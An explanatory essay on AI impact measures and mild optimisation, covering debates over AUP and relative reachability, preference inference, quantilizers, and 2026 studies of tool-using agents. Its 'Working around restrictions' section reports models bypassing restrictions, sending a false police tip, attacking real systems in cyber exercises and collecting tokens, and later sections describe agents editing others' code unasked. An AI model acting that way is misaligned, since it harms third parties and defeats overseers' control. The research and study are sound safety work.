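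Shah's other example was AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. Building it changed very little in the physical world. If people had regarded losing at Go to a machine as a catastrophe, a neutral measure would probably have missed that catastrophe. Turner objected that this made the criticism impossible to refute, and asked for a terrible outcome that really would count as low-impact. Shah conceded that he had no proof, but thought anyone proposing a measure should explain why his argument didn't apply to it. Turner answered that similar predictions about impact measures had already turned out wrong, and that one person had produced AUP in two months of work.

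### A bucket by the pool

Armstrong gave the best-known illustration of the problem. A robot has to cross a shallow pool with a bucket of water at its edge. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool water. The robot's quickest route is to run straight through, kicking the bucket into the pool.

Whether the robot can undo this depends on why people want the water. If they just need a bucketful, the robot can refill the bucket from the pool. If somebody has balanced the salts for an industrial process, restoring the mixture will take a lot of work. If the water is from the last bath someone's husband took before he died, nothing can replace it.

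A neutral measure must give the same penalty whenever the physical facts are the same. Suppose that kicking over the bucket has a measured impact of 0.2 and that the shortcut is worth 0.1 to the robot. The robot takes the shortcut if the penalty weight is below 0.5 and walks around the bucket if it is above. No weight makes it kick over the ordinary water but spare the bathwater. Always walking around isn't a general solution either. Armstrong pointed out that nearly every action does large and irreversible harm according to *some* utility function, so an AI that avoided all such actions would do nothing.

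Readers suggested that the AI could look at consequences instead. If the water is for a nuclear reactor that will explode if the salts are wrong, an AI that forecasts the explosion can tell this bucket from an ordinary one. Another reader thought AUP would protect an expensive mixture more than a cheap one, because replacing it would use up resources that help with many goals. These answers work fairly well for the industrial water but not for the bathwater, which has no special use and matters only because somebody cares about it.

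Krakovna told AXRP in 2021 that she wasn't sure how much she liked the bucket example, but she agreed with Shah that a measure probably can't be both neutral and useful. She didn't think this mattered much. Designers could put some information about human preferences into the measure through the way the AI represents the world, or by giving some options more weight than others. In her discussion with Armstrong, she had suggested that this would be acceptable as long as it took less information than learning human values in full. Armstrong agreed, and thought reduced impact needed only some human preferences, since people with very different values can agree about what counts as a small change.

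### Turner's answer

Turner thought the argument about the bucket started from the wrong question. If impact depends on people's ability to get what they want, a designer needn't decide whether salts or molecules matter. Turner suggested that a $20,000 bonus would matter about as much to someone who didn't know what anything is made of as to someone who did.

Turner expected an AUP agent to walk around the bucket, because kicking it would affect many of the auxiliary goals. More importantly, an AI that doesn't take power away from people leaves them able to correct it, even if it sometimes spills water they value. Armstrong replied that the robot must sometimes kick the bucket, and that only human preferences determine when. Krakovna added that a measure without access to those preferences could penalize spilling precious water and worthless water equally.

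Turner's answer makes more sense if the aim is only to prevent catastrophes. Losing the bathwater is sad for one person, but it doesn't stop anyone from switching off the robot. Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, pointed out that an AI meeting only this lower standard could still do a great deal of ordinary harm, so it would be a poor choice for inventing a better widget or helping someone's career. Dai thought people would have to reserve it for work that reduces much larger risks.

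### Preferences in the furniture

An impact measure can also reflect human preferences that nobody wrote into it. Lindner and colleagues treat the designers' ideal reward as having two parts, one for the task and one for how the AI should treat its surroundings. People have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so penalizing change approximates the second part. This helps explain why apparently neutral measures do well in tests with vases, since the baseline already includes the vase in the place somebody chose for it. The approximation fails when a change would be an improvement, and Lindner and colleagues conclude that current measures still need some notion of which effects are good or bad.

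Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this observation into a method for learning what people mind. A robot arrives in a room where a person, Alice, has been living. It sees only the room as she left it. For each reward function θ that Alice might have, the robot calculates how likely she would have been to leave the room in its present state, s₀:

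P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(history | θ)

The sum covers every history of Alice's actions that ends in s₀. The robot assumes that she usually, but not always, chose actions that served her goals. It looks for the θ that makes s₀ most likely, while favouring modest values of θ over extreme ones. It then adds this inferred reward to the one its designers gave it for the task.

For example, suppose Alice has crossed the room five times, and each time could choose between two equally short routes, one of which would have smashed a vase. If she didn't care about the vase and chose at random, the vase had a 1 in 32 chance of surviving. If she did care, it was almost certain to survive. The intact vase is therefore strong evidence that she cares, though nobody has told the robot anything about vases.

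Shah and colleagues compared this method with three others in small gridworlds. The first used only the task reward, the second penalized any change in a list of features, and the third used relative reachability.

| Test | Task reward only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
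| Apples to pick, but no task reward | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Train needs a battery, and the reward mentions it | Passes | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Passes |
| Train needs a battery, and the reward doesn't mention it | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Vase that Alice never went near | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |

In the train test, the agent penalized for any change immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays in one place. The agent using the new method learned that the train's condition mattered but its position didn't. In the harder battery test, the robot saw that one of two batteries was gone and the train was still running, inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and used the other battery to keep it going. The impact penalties discouraged this because using a battery is irreversible. The clearest advantage of learning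 preferences is that the robot can make a permanent change that people want.

The last test shows that the method can't learn that people value something if they made no effort to create or preserve it. Alice's route never took her near the vase, so the vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, and the robot walked straight over it. The robot did avoid the vase when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then also considered routes on which she might have broken it. Shah and colleagues give the more serious example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people need but didn't put there. A robot that infers what people want from the effort they made wouldn't infer that they want oxygen.

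The robot also had a perfect model of how its world worked and a list of features that the designers had written by hand, including the number of broken vases. A similar robot at the pool could not learn that the salt balance mattered unless somebody had put salt on the list. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) removed much of this handwork by training neural networks to pick out features and to work backwards from a state to the actions that probably led to it. In a physics simulator, the agent could reproduce a skill after seeing a single moment of a performance. Copying a skill is a different problem from sparing things that people value, but the result shows that the basic inference can work outside a gridworld.

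### Reading the reward as a clue

The reward function itself is another source of information, if the AI treats it as evidence about what its designer wanted. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers choose rewards that work well in the situations they have in mind:

P(given reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is how well the resulting behaviour would score on the true reward in the training environment, β measures the designer's skill, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

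"Inverse Reward Design" describes a test in a gridworld called Lavaland. The designer trained a robot on a map of dirt and grass, but the test map was 5% lava. The robot would have behaved the same on the training map whether lava carried a penalty of 10 or a bonus of 10, so it could not infer from the given reward which one the designer would want. The robot considered a range of possible rewards and planned for the worst of them, which led it to avoid the lava. This worked reliably when the robot could identify each kind of terrain. It also helped when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava, but it worked less well when a classifier had first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target.

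The robot is cautious about anything its designer may not have considered, even though it has no impact penalty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason. It would presumably also avoid an unfamiliar bucket, whatever was in it. They suggest the robot use its uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer a question.

Asking people is the most direct way to learn what they mind. Lindner and colleagues describe a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which an AI asks an overseer which features of the environment it may change, choosing the most informative questions. Naiff and Goel propose having people rate the impact of actions and training a model on their ratings. They would do this training after the model has learned how the world works, perhaps with a separate classifier, so that it doesn't alter the model's understanding. They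 warn that the AI might learn to manipulate the classifier.

### Is impact easier to learn than values?

If designers have to teach an AI about human preferences anyway, they might do better to teach it human values and drop the impact penalty. Naiff and Goel give several reasons why impact should be easier to specify than human values. An impact measure needs to be accurate only for small changes, because it just has to steer the AI away from large ones. It can also overestimate an impact, which makes the AI less useful but not more dangerous. And it can use rough substitutes for what people care about. Few people value the moon for its own sake, but its disappearance would affect so many other things that a measure could safely count it as a large impact.

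People also disagree less about impact than about values. Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland had a large impact, though not that it was good. Naiff and Goel suggest that when people do disagree, the AI could use the highest estimate. If d_A and d_B are the impacts of an action according to two people, the combined impact is

d = max(d_A, d_B)

This is reasonable for two people but looks much less practical for a billion, because somebody will object strongly to almost anything. Designers would have to decide whose objections count, which is again a question about values.

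Turner had a different worry about learned measures. An impact penalty is most useful when an attempt to give the AI human values has failed, but if the penalty depends on the same kind of learning, both may fail together. The objection is strongest when a single learned model supplies both the goal and the penalty. Krakovna saw a possible advantage in keeping the two separate, even if both are learned, because people could then inspect the part of the reward that penalizes impact.

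### The 2019 debate

In 2019 Oliver Habryka recommended a research grant for Turner because of the way Turner did research, but he said that work on impact measures was very unlikely to bring much progress on the core problems of AI alignment. Turner responded by asking other researchers why they were pessimistic.

Filan answered that switching on any important computer changes the weather, when people meet and which children they have. A measure that ignores these effects but counts the ones people care about needs a description of the world much like their own. He suspected that getting such a description would take about as much human input as learning values, which would make the measure unnecessary. He called this an impression more than a belief.

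A reader, Vaniver, argued that splitting a problem in two helps only if the parts are independent. Suppose a faulty goal assigns a value of 100 to an outcome that people would value at 1. The AI will accept a penalty of 50 to get it, even if the penalty is exactly right. Armstrong's upper limit on the goal reduces this danger, but someone still has to put the goal and the penalty on a common scale. Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, added that a slightly wrong penalty could make an AI's overall goal worse. He preferred to limit how hard the AI optimises.

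Christiano had raised a broader doubt, which Turner included in the question. He expected things to go wrong gradually, as AIs made the world faster and more complicated until people could no longer steer it. People would want AIs to help them manage this, and it isn't clear that the bad outcomes would involve more impact than the good ones. Turner had replied that limiting each AI's impact would at least slow the process, and might make it possible to build safe AIs that answer technical questions.

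Krakovna took the problems of irrelevant details and butterfly effects seriously, but she thought neutrality was the wrong test. The method that infers preferences from the state of a room already seemed to her easier than learning values in general, and it needed no human input beyond the room itself. Even Vaniver thought the research had been informative, because it showed how much a measure depends on how the AI describes the world. Turner later shared much of the pessimism about using impact measures, but not about the value of studying them.

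Barnett also thought that critics were sometimes faulting impact measures for failing at jobs their supporters had never given them. In 2019 he distinguished four possible uses:

- **A brake on an AI that is still learning human values.** It might start with the laundry and dishes, and take on work such as running a company only once it had much more evidence about what people want.
- **A precaution during training.** Training might produce a system with a dangerous goal of its own, and a penalty could limit the damage before anyone noticed.
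- **A permanent limit on an AI with a narrow job.** Examples include answering questions or carrying out one important task.
- **A way to think more clearly.** Work on impact might help researchers to define related ideas, such as safe shutdown, even if nobody ever used a penalty.

Shah's argument matters most for the permanent limit, because an AI under that limit has to be safe and useful for as long as it runs. The brake doesn't have to be neutral, since the AI is learning values anyway and its designers can relax the brake later. An AI in training doesn't have to accomplish much in the outside world, so a crude penalty that blocks many harmless actions might be acceptable. But the designers would need to find the system's goal and attach a penalty to it, and Barnett admitted that he found it hard to imagine exactly how.

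## Do impact penalties work on today's AI agents?

The agents in the gridworlds and SafeLife learned to move around a grid, but most AI agents in use today are language models that use tools to search the web, edit files, send emails or run commands. Their impact is harder to calculate because nobody can list the states of the internet or work out the Q-value of sending an email, whereas a computer can work out which states of a small gridworld an agent could still reach. In another way, measuring impact is easier, because language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people mind. Their designers may not have to tell them about vases and pedestrians, provided they can get the models to act on what they have learned.

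### Working around restrictions

Several incidents in 2026 show what side effects these agents can have. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude models, which often worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a token or fee requirement to reach restricted data, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of their web-reading tool.

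Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the server belonged to a university and that the form sent an invented tip to a police department. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal, but switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools worked. It didn't publish the number of incidents or the number of transcripts it had searched, so these cases don't show how common the behaviour is.

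Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) does give a rate for a much riskier kind of task: Claude Mythos 5 went beyond a cybersecurity exercise and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The UK government's AI Security Institute had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

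In September 2026 Anthropic examined other incidents from hacking exercises and found that the models had kept trying to solve the assigned exercise, except when they tried to end it. When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely and attacked anyway. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had occasionally sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks and aggressively collected authentication tokens, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. These are side effects in Armstrong's sense, because the agents pursued their assigned tasks and disregarded other things people cared about.

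His penalty probably would not have prevented them all. A false tip adds one message to a police department's inbox, moves no share prices, and leaves almost every state of the world as reachable as before. Reading a database without paying the fee changes even less. AUP might have discouraged the agents from taking over a server or collecting tokens, since both would make them more capable. But people objected to the tip because it was false, and to the database query because the agent had no right to make it, and neither objection depends on the size of the change.

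### Scores instead of Q-values

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, adapts AUP to agents like these. The scores that take the place of Q-values come from a group of evaluators, or *overseers*. An overseer can be a smaller language model, a simple rule, or anything else that can give an action a number. At each step, the method works as follows:

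1. The main agent considers several actions and gives each one a utility score U. One of them must be a cautious default a₀, such as doing nothing or leaving the decision to a person.
2. Every overseer scores every action. The score from overseer *i* is q_i.
3. The penalty for an action is the total distance between its scores and the default's scores: Δ(s, a) = Σ |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest value of U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a).
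5. The system observes the loss, which runs from 0 for no harm to 1, and changes the penalty weight: λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(loss − target).

The target is the average loss that the designers will tolerate, and η (eta) sets how quickly the weight changes.

Suppose an agent in an adventure game can steal a horse, buy one, or walk away (the default). The agent gives these actions utilities of 8, 6 and 3. Two overseers rate each action out of 10, one for harmlessness and the other for honesty.

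| Action | U | Harmlessness | Honesty | Penalty Δ | Score if λ = 0 | Score if λ = 0.2 | Score if λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal | 8 | 3 | 2 | 13 | 8 | 5.4 | −44 |
| Buy | 6 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 5.8 | 2 |
| Walk away | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The agent steals the horse if λ is below about 0.17, buys it if λ is between 0.17 and 3, and does neither if λ is higher. With Armstrong's fixed weight, the designers would have to find this range themselves, but here they only choose a target, such as a loss of 0.05.

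If theft counts as a loss of 1 and η is 0.1, each theft raises λ by 0.095 and each honest step lowers it by 0.005. Starting from a λ of 0, the agent steals twice, which raises λ to 0.19. It then buys five horses, which lowers λ to 0.165, and steals again. From then on, it steals once in every 20 steps, the rate the designers said they would tolerate. The method finds a suitable weight by letting the agent do harm and then tightening the restriction, which it loosens again whenever the agent behaves well.

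### What the guarantee covers

Overman and Bayati proved that after *n* steps the average loss is at most

target + ( (λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1 ) / n

Here λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is the weight at which the agent always chooses the default. The proof assumes that the default causes no loss. Once λ reaches λ̄, the agent therefore causes no loss and λ can only fall, so λ never rises more than one step above λ̄. Every loss above the target raises λ, so the total excess loss can't exceed the amount needed to raise λ to that ceiling.

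In the horse example, λ̄ is 3. After 100 steps, the formula guarantees only that the average loss is at most 36%, although the agent would have stolen seven times. After 10,000 steps, that maximum falls to 5.3%. The guarantee is unusually strong in one respect, because it holds for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary has chosen.

Its assumptions are more demanding. Somebody has to observe the loss after every step. Overman and Bayati show that the method can cope with limited delays and with errors that average out to zero, but if an agent regularly hid its thefts, the errors wouldn't average out. The system would record a loss of 0 each time and give the agent more freedom. The default must also be safe, and doing nothing isn't safe for a car on a winding road.

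The overseers also have to score every other action differently from the default. If they can't distinguish a harmful action from the default, no weight will deter the agent from choosing it, and if they barely can, the weight has to be very large. For example, if the harmful action's utility is 10 points higher than the default's, the weight λ must reach 5 when the penalty Δ is 2, and 100 when Δ is 0.1.

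Even when all of these assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the average violation rate. With a target of 5%, an agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day could cause 50 violations daily. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. Armstrong designed his penalty for an AI whose first serious failure might be impossible to recover from, in which case raising λ afterward would not help.

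### A test in a text game

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the game and scored the available actions, usually about five at a time. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, served as overseers and rated the actions for harm, honesty, respect for people's autonomy, fairness and trust. The results below are averages over ten 100-step runs of one game.

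| Agent | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the default | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With a target violation rate of 15%, the agent committed about two-fifths fewer violations than without a penalty and earned about as much reward. The 5% target reduced the reward by about a quarter. The method also kept violations near the chosen rates in a coding test, where weaker models reviewed the work of a stronger agent that had been told to misbehave.

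The game made one assumption, that the agent has a safe default, easy to satisfy. It had no option to do nothing, so the default was whichever action had the fewest violations according to a separate set of calls to Sonnet 4.5. The loss was the number of violations above that minimum, so the default's loss was always zero. The experiment is good evidence that the method can adjust λ to reach a target when violations are counted reliably. It doesn't test whether an agent outside a game would have a safe default, or whether anyone would notice the harm it did.

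The penalty also differs from AUP's in what it measures. Turner's auxiliary rewards could be random because they measured what the agent was able to do. These overseers judge whether an action is harmful or dishonest, so the penalty depends on a language model's understanding of human values. Like AUP's, it counts differences in both directions. In AUP, this discouraged the agent from gaining power, but here it penalises an action that is kinder than the default as much as one that is crueller by the same amount.

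### Penalising harms on a list

A simpler approach is to list particular harms and penalise those. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained agents this way. After each action, a program checks a set of fixed rules, such as whether the agent has deleted something important or called someone outside business hours. The agent loses points for breaking a rule and earns some for carrying out a required precaution. It also earns the usual reward for completing its task.

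The penalty can help even when the agent never succeeds. A common training method has the agent attempt the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Without a penalty, four failed attempts would all score 0, and the agent would learn nothing from them. If the penalty takes one point from an attempt that used a destructive command, the average falls to −0.25. That attempt is then 0.75 below average and the others are 0.25 above it, so training discourages the destructive command.

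Li and Shi tested an impact penalty on a small language model that worked by typing commands into a computer. Agents trained only on results broke 3.71 rules per attempt, and agents trained with the penalty broke 0.66. Their success rates were about 12% and 10% respectively, too close together and too low to show whether the penalty made the agents less useful. The penalized agents took about three times as many productive actions as the others, so they didn't break fewer rules simply by doing nothing. In a separate test, Li and Shi removed the reward for completing the task and kept only a penalty. The agents learned to do nothing, so success dropped to zero in every run. Armstrong wanted doing nothing to be a safe fallback, but an agent that learns to do nothing too early never learns the task.

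*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studied a side effect of agents helping each other. Two agents worked on separate tasks in a shared codebase, and each owned some of the files. An agent that needed a change to the other's file was supposed to ask a reviewer, but the reviewer soon stopped responding. The file's owner then often made the change as a favour, although nobody had told it to help. In the tests of the impact penalty, the obvious change always broke something that belonged to an absent team, and a more careful change would have met the same need without harm.

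The agents earned 10 points for each test that their own work passed. Choudhury and colleagues told both agents that they would each lose 10 points for every failed test of the absent team's code. They gave this penalty in the prompt, with reports of the points lost so far, and did not train the agents further. They compared this penalty with automatic reports that identified which earlier edits had broken the absent team's code.

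| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Favours that did harm | Tasks with a harmful favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34% |
| Penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17% |
| Reports on the cause of the damage | 87% | 20.7% | 18% |

The last column is the product of the other two. The penalty halved the proportion of tasks in which a favour did harm, mostly by making the favours safer. If the favours had become rarer but no safer, the proportion would still have been 31%. In one case, an agent without the penalty raised a size limit from 100 to 1,000 for every service. With the penalty, the agents created a separate limit for the one service that needed it. But the penalty also prevented some harmless help. In another case, an agent without the penalty made a safe change, which the owner approved, but with the penalty it didn't make that change.

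The reports on past damage worked about as well as the penalty, and the agents completed more of their tasks. Telling agents to make only the changes their own tasks required stopped the favours, but the agents that needed those favours couldn't finish their work. When the reviewer kept responding, the agents did no favours, and 93% of the tasks that needed a change succeeded. Much of the problem therefore came from agents having no legitimate way to get the work done.

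The choice of model mattered even more than the penalty. Without any penalty in the main experiment, 0–1.4% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's favours on tasks of this kind did harm, compared with up to 75% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's. Anthropic's own tests also found large differences between models. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's rate of destructive actions in a coding tool as 18–25%, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6. These rates are high partly because the testers had supplied the beginning of the model's response. Anthropic's monitoring found Mythos Preview getting round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses, which could still be up to 100 in every million.

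### Harms that nobody listed

All of these penalties require someone to define harm, which Armstrong wanted to avoid. This might be unnecessary with language models if they avoided obvious harms without being told to.

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether impact penalties work on today's AI agents. Nine models drove tractors in a simulated corn harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or go around it, which usually took 2 units of fuel out of about 200. A tractor that hit a rock lost 10 units and was damaged. All nine models avoided at least 99% of the rocks, so they understood the controls and the penalties.

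The models were far less consistent about animals. When the instructions said that the drivers' morality would also be scored, without defining it, the share of animals they ran over ranged from 0.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 98.8% for GPT-4o mini. Five of the six models that reasoned before answering stayed below 6%. When Brazilek and colleagues removed the reference to morality, all six of these reasoning models ran over more than 84%. Avoiding animals did not stop GPT-5.6 Terra from bringing in the best harvest.

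This is Yudkowsky's distinction between what a machine understands and what it wants. The models could tell that running over a pig might be wrong, but most acted on this only when the instructions made morality part of the job. Even then, adding four lines about how the tractor worked raised the kill rate from 3% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 4% to 39% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while irrelevant text of the same length made no difference. A model might take more care with a real tractor than in a game that describes driving over animals as having no penalty, but the result is a reason not to rely on a general request to behave well.

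Designers can also label kinds of action instead of particular harms. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) gives every tool one of four labels, depending on whether it calculates something without outside data, reads data, makes a change that someone can correct later, or does something irreversible. Sending an email counts as irreversible because nobody can make the recipient forget it. The agent must ask the user before using any irreversible tool. Like relative reachability, this approach focuses on permanent changes, but a person judges each tool in advance, so nobody has to calculate which states the agent could still reach.

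Before training, a small model deleted or sent things without permission 94 times in one set of tests. Kovalenko and Redchych trained it on examples of correct behaviour, and it learned to ask before using the tools in those examples. The habit only partly carried over to unfamiliar tools, because the model had learned to associate asking with particular tool names. Showing it the labels helped only a little. Adding examples of what not to do gave no benefit beyond further training on good examples. Li and Shi similarly found that their penalty didn't work reliably without a reward for taking the right precautions.

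The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, already lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. These labels are advisory under the standard, so an agent can ignore them. Developers can also get them wrong, and the labels can be too broad to be useful. A tool for submitting web forms would have the same label whether the agent used it to book a table or to send the police a false tip.

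## Can we limit how hard an AI optimises instead?

An impact penalty changes an AI's goal, but the AI still looks for the plan with the highest score, so it may exploit any flaw in the penalty. Another option, which Demski preferred in the 2019 debate, is to make the AI optimise less. Armstrong had considered this before he turned to measuring impact. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, he wrote that the most obvious route to reduced impact was an AI that settles for a good enough result, but that this had "proved unlikely to work".

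### Stopping at good enough

The economist Herbert Simon called this kind of choice *satisficing*. A satisficer accepts any option that reaches a set threshold. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), a study of choice behaviour, argues that satisficing is more than a low-effort way to approximate the best option, because reaching the threshold changes what the agent does next. The threshold also has to be realistic. In that study, a simple learning program never settled on an option when its threshold was too high.

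Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) describes a satisficer whose threshold is an expected total of nine paperclips. It can stop once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, and has no need to make more or to keep counting them. But if it can rewrite its own program, an easy way to reach the threshold is to become a maximiser. Armstrong's reason is that, in general,

E[U | a maximiser of U exists] ≥ E[U | a satisficer of U exists]

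Here E[U] is the expected number of paperclips. A satisficer doesn't always make the best decision, so a maximiser should do at least as well. A satisficer with a complicated plan could therefore turn itself into a maximiser to carry out the plan.

One reader gave an example in which a satisficer must become a maximiser to succeed. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of nine expected paperclips, is on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, she gets ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, so her expected total is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is too low. A maximiser would refuse the nine and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so Sally can reach her threshold only by becoming one before the toss.

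Other readers objected that a satisficer already on course to reach its threshold has no reason to change, but it has no reason to stay the same either. By March 2015 Armstrong thought this was the real problem, because a satisficer's goal leaves its behaviour undefined. Suppose it needs one paperclip and can get one by pressing a button. It could press the button and stop, or take over the world first and then press the button. Both plans reach the threshold, so the goal gives it no reason to prefer the first.

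A threshold on the expected total also permits absurd gambles. A 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips counts as ten expected paperclips, so Armstrong's satisficer could accept it. The designers could prevent this by counting at most nine paperclips in any outcome before averaging. But this would make the AI a maximiser with a limited utility function, like the ones in Armstrong's impact designs, and it might still take over the world to become slightly more certain of making nine paperclips.

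Armstrong tried to build the idea of "minimum required" effort into a satisficer that same month. In his list of proposals, *New(ish) AI control ideas*, he now notes that he has "big doubts" about this one.

### Aiming for a range

Later researchers have tried to specify what a satisficer should do when many plans are good enough. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* starts with a simple goal, which is to make the expected value of some variable equal a target. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, extend this to several variables and a range of acceptable results. Their example is an agent that has to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. If *o* and *a* are the numbers of oranges and apples and *c* is the total cost in euros, the agent should make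 their expected values satisfy

o + a = 10 and c ≤ 10

The agent first calculates which expected totals it could achieve from each state. Before each action, it chooses probabilities for its options so that the average result stays within the acceptable range. After the action, it updates its target for the remaining steps. For example, if it has bought four apples, it needs six more pieces of fruit. Dima and colleagues proved that the agent will meet any achievable target if it has a correct model of a finite world in which no state ever occurs twice.

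This partly answers Armstrong's complaint. There are usually many ways to stay within the range, so designers can add safety rules for choosing between them without making the task impossible. But somebody still has to supply those rules. The guarantee also covers only averages, so an agent that bought nothing half the time and twenty apples for €20 the other half would still meet the target.

### Choosing at random from the best actions

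Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed a different way to decide between good actions, which is to favour the ones that a person might ordinarily take. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the design, which Taylor called a *quantilizer*. It works as follows:

1. The designers choose a base distribution B, which gives every action a probability. B(a) might be the probability that a person would take action *a*.
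2. The AI ranks the actions by expected utility.
3. It keeps the best actions, up to a total probability of q under B, and discards the rest.
4. It picks one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to B.

If q is 1, the AI simply imitates the base distribution. As q gets closer to 0, the AI behaves more like a maximiser.

Because the remaining actions have a total probability of q, the AI has to divide each one's probability by q to make them add up to 1. The new probability P(a) is therefore B(a)/q for an action that the AI keeps and 0 for one that it discards. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If c(a) is the harm that an action does, and harm can't be negative, then

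Σ P(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ B(a) × c(a)

The expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be under the base distribution. The bound holds for every kind of harm, so the designers don't have to list what people care about or measure the AI's impact. They only need a base distribution that is safe enough.

For example, suppose an AI can choose between a million actions that a person would be equally likely to take, and the one with the highest utility would cause a catastrophe. A person has a one in a million chance of choosing it, while a maximiser is certain to. A quantilizer with a q of 0.01 picks at random from the best 10,000 actions, so its chance is one in 10,000. With a q of 0.1, the chance falls to one in 100,000.

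Taylor also proved that no other method with the same protection does better at the task. *When to use quantilization* explains this using a cap on how much more likely any action can become. If the cap is 100, the best strategy is to make the highest-ranked action 100 times as likely as in the base distribution, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This covers the top 1% of the base distribution, so the result is a quantilizer with a q of 0.01.

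The same cap deals with Armstrong's worry about satisficers. Building a maximiser may be a good way to reach a threshold, but people would rarely do it, so a quantilizer would rarely do it either. MIRI gives the similar example of an AI that could reduce cancer rates by causing more deaths from another disease. A quantilizer would be unlikely to choose this plan, however well it scored.

### Where the bound is weak

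A small risk can be unacceptable if the harm is large enough. Suppose a person's action has a one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth. The expected number of deaths is 8,000, and with a q of 0.01 it could rise to 800,000 for a single decision.

Repeated decisions can make the bound much weaker. If a disaster requires three unusual actions in a row, and a person would take each of them one time in a thousand, a person would cause the disaster one time in a billion. An AI that quantilizes each action separately with a q of 0.01 could take each of them one time in ten, and so cause the disaster one time in a thousand. The risk is a million times higher because it is multiplied by 100 at each of the three steps.

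The AI could instead quantilize entire plans, so that the bound applies only once. In the example, the risk would then be at most one in ten million. But this makes the AI less useful for long tasks. A person would make a top-tenth choice at all ten steps of a plan only once in ten billion attempts, and a quantilizer with a q of 0.01 would almost never choose such a plan.

MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. A quantilizer's behaviour also depends heavily on its base distribution. If it includes many harmful human actions that score well, the quantilizer will make those more common.

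### Staying close to a trusted model

A quantilizer needs a way to estimate what a person would do, and language models provide one. Developers first train a *base model* to predict text, most of which people wrote, and then use reinforcement learning to make its answers earn more reward. During this second stage, they often subtract a penalty for moving too far from the base model. The usual measure is Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It was always infinite for Armstrong's worlds with and without the AI, but it works here because the base model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability:

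D = Σ P(a) × log[ P(a) / B(a) ]

Here P(a) is the probability that the newly trained model gives an answer *a*, and B(a) is the probability under the base model.

For a quantilizer, P(a)/B(a) is 1/q for every action it might take, so D is log(1/q). With a q of 0.01, that is about 4.6 *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms. But a limit of 4.6 nats is much less safe than the quantilizer, because it restricts only the average of log(P(a)/B(a)), not the ratio for each action. In the worst case, a model could stay within that limit and raise the probability of a one-in-a-million action to about 38%. With a limit of 14 nats, it could take that action every time.

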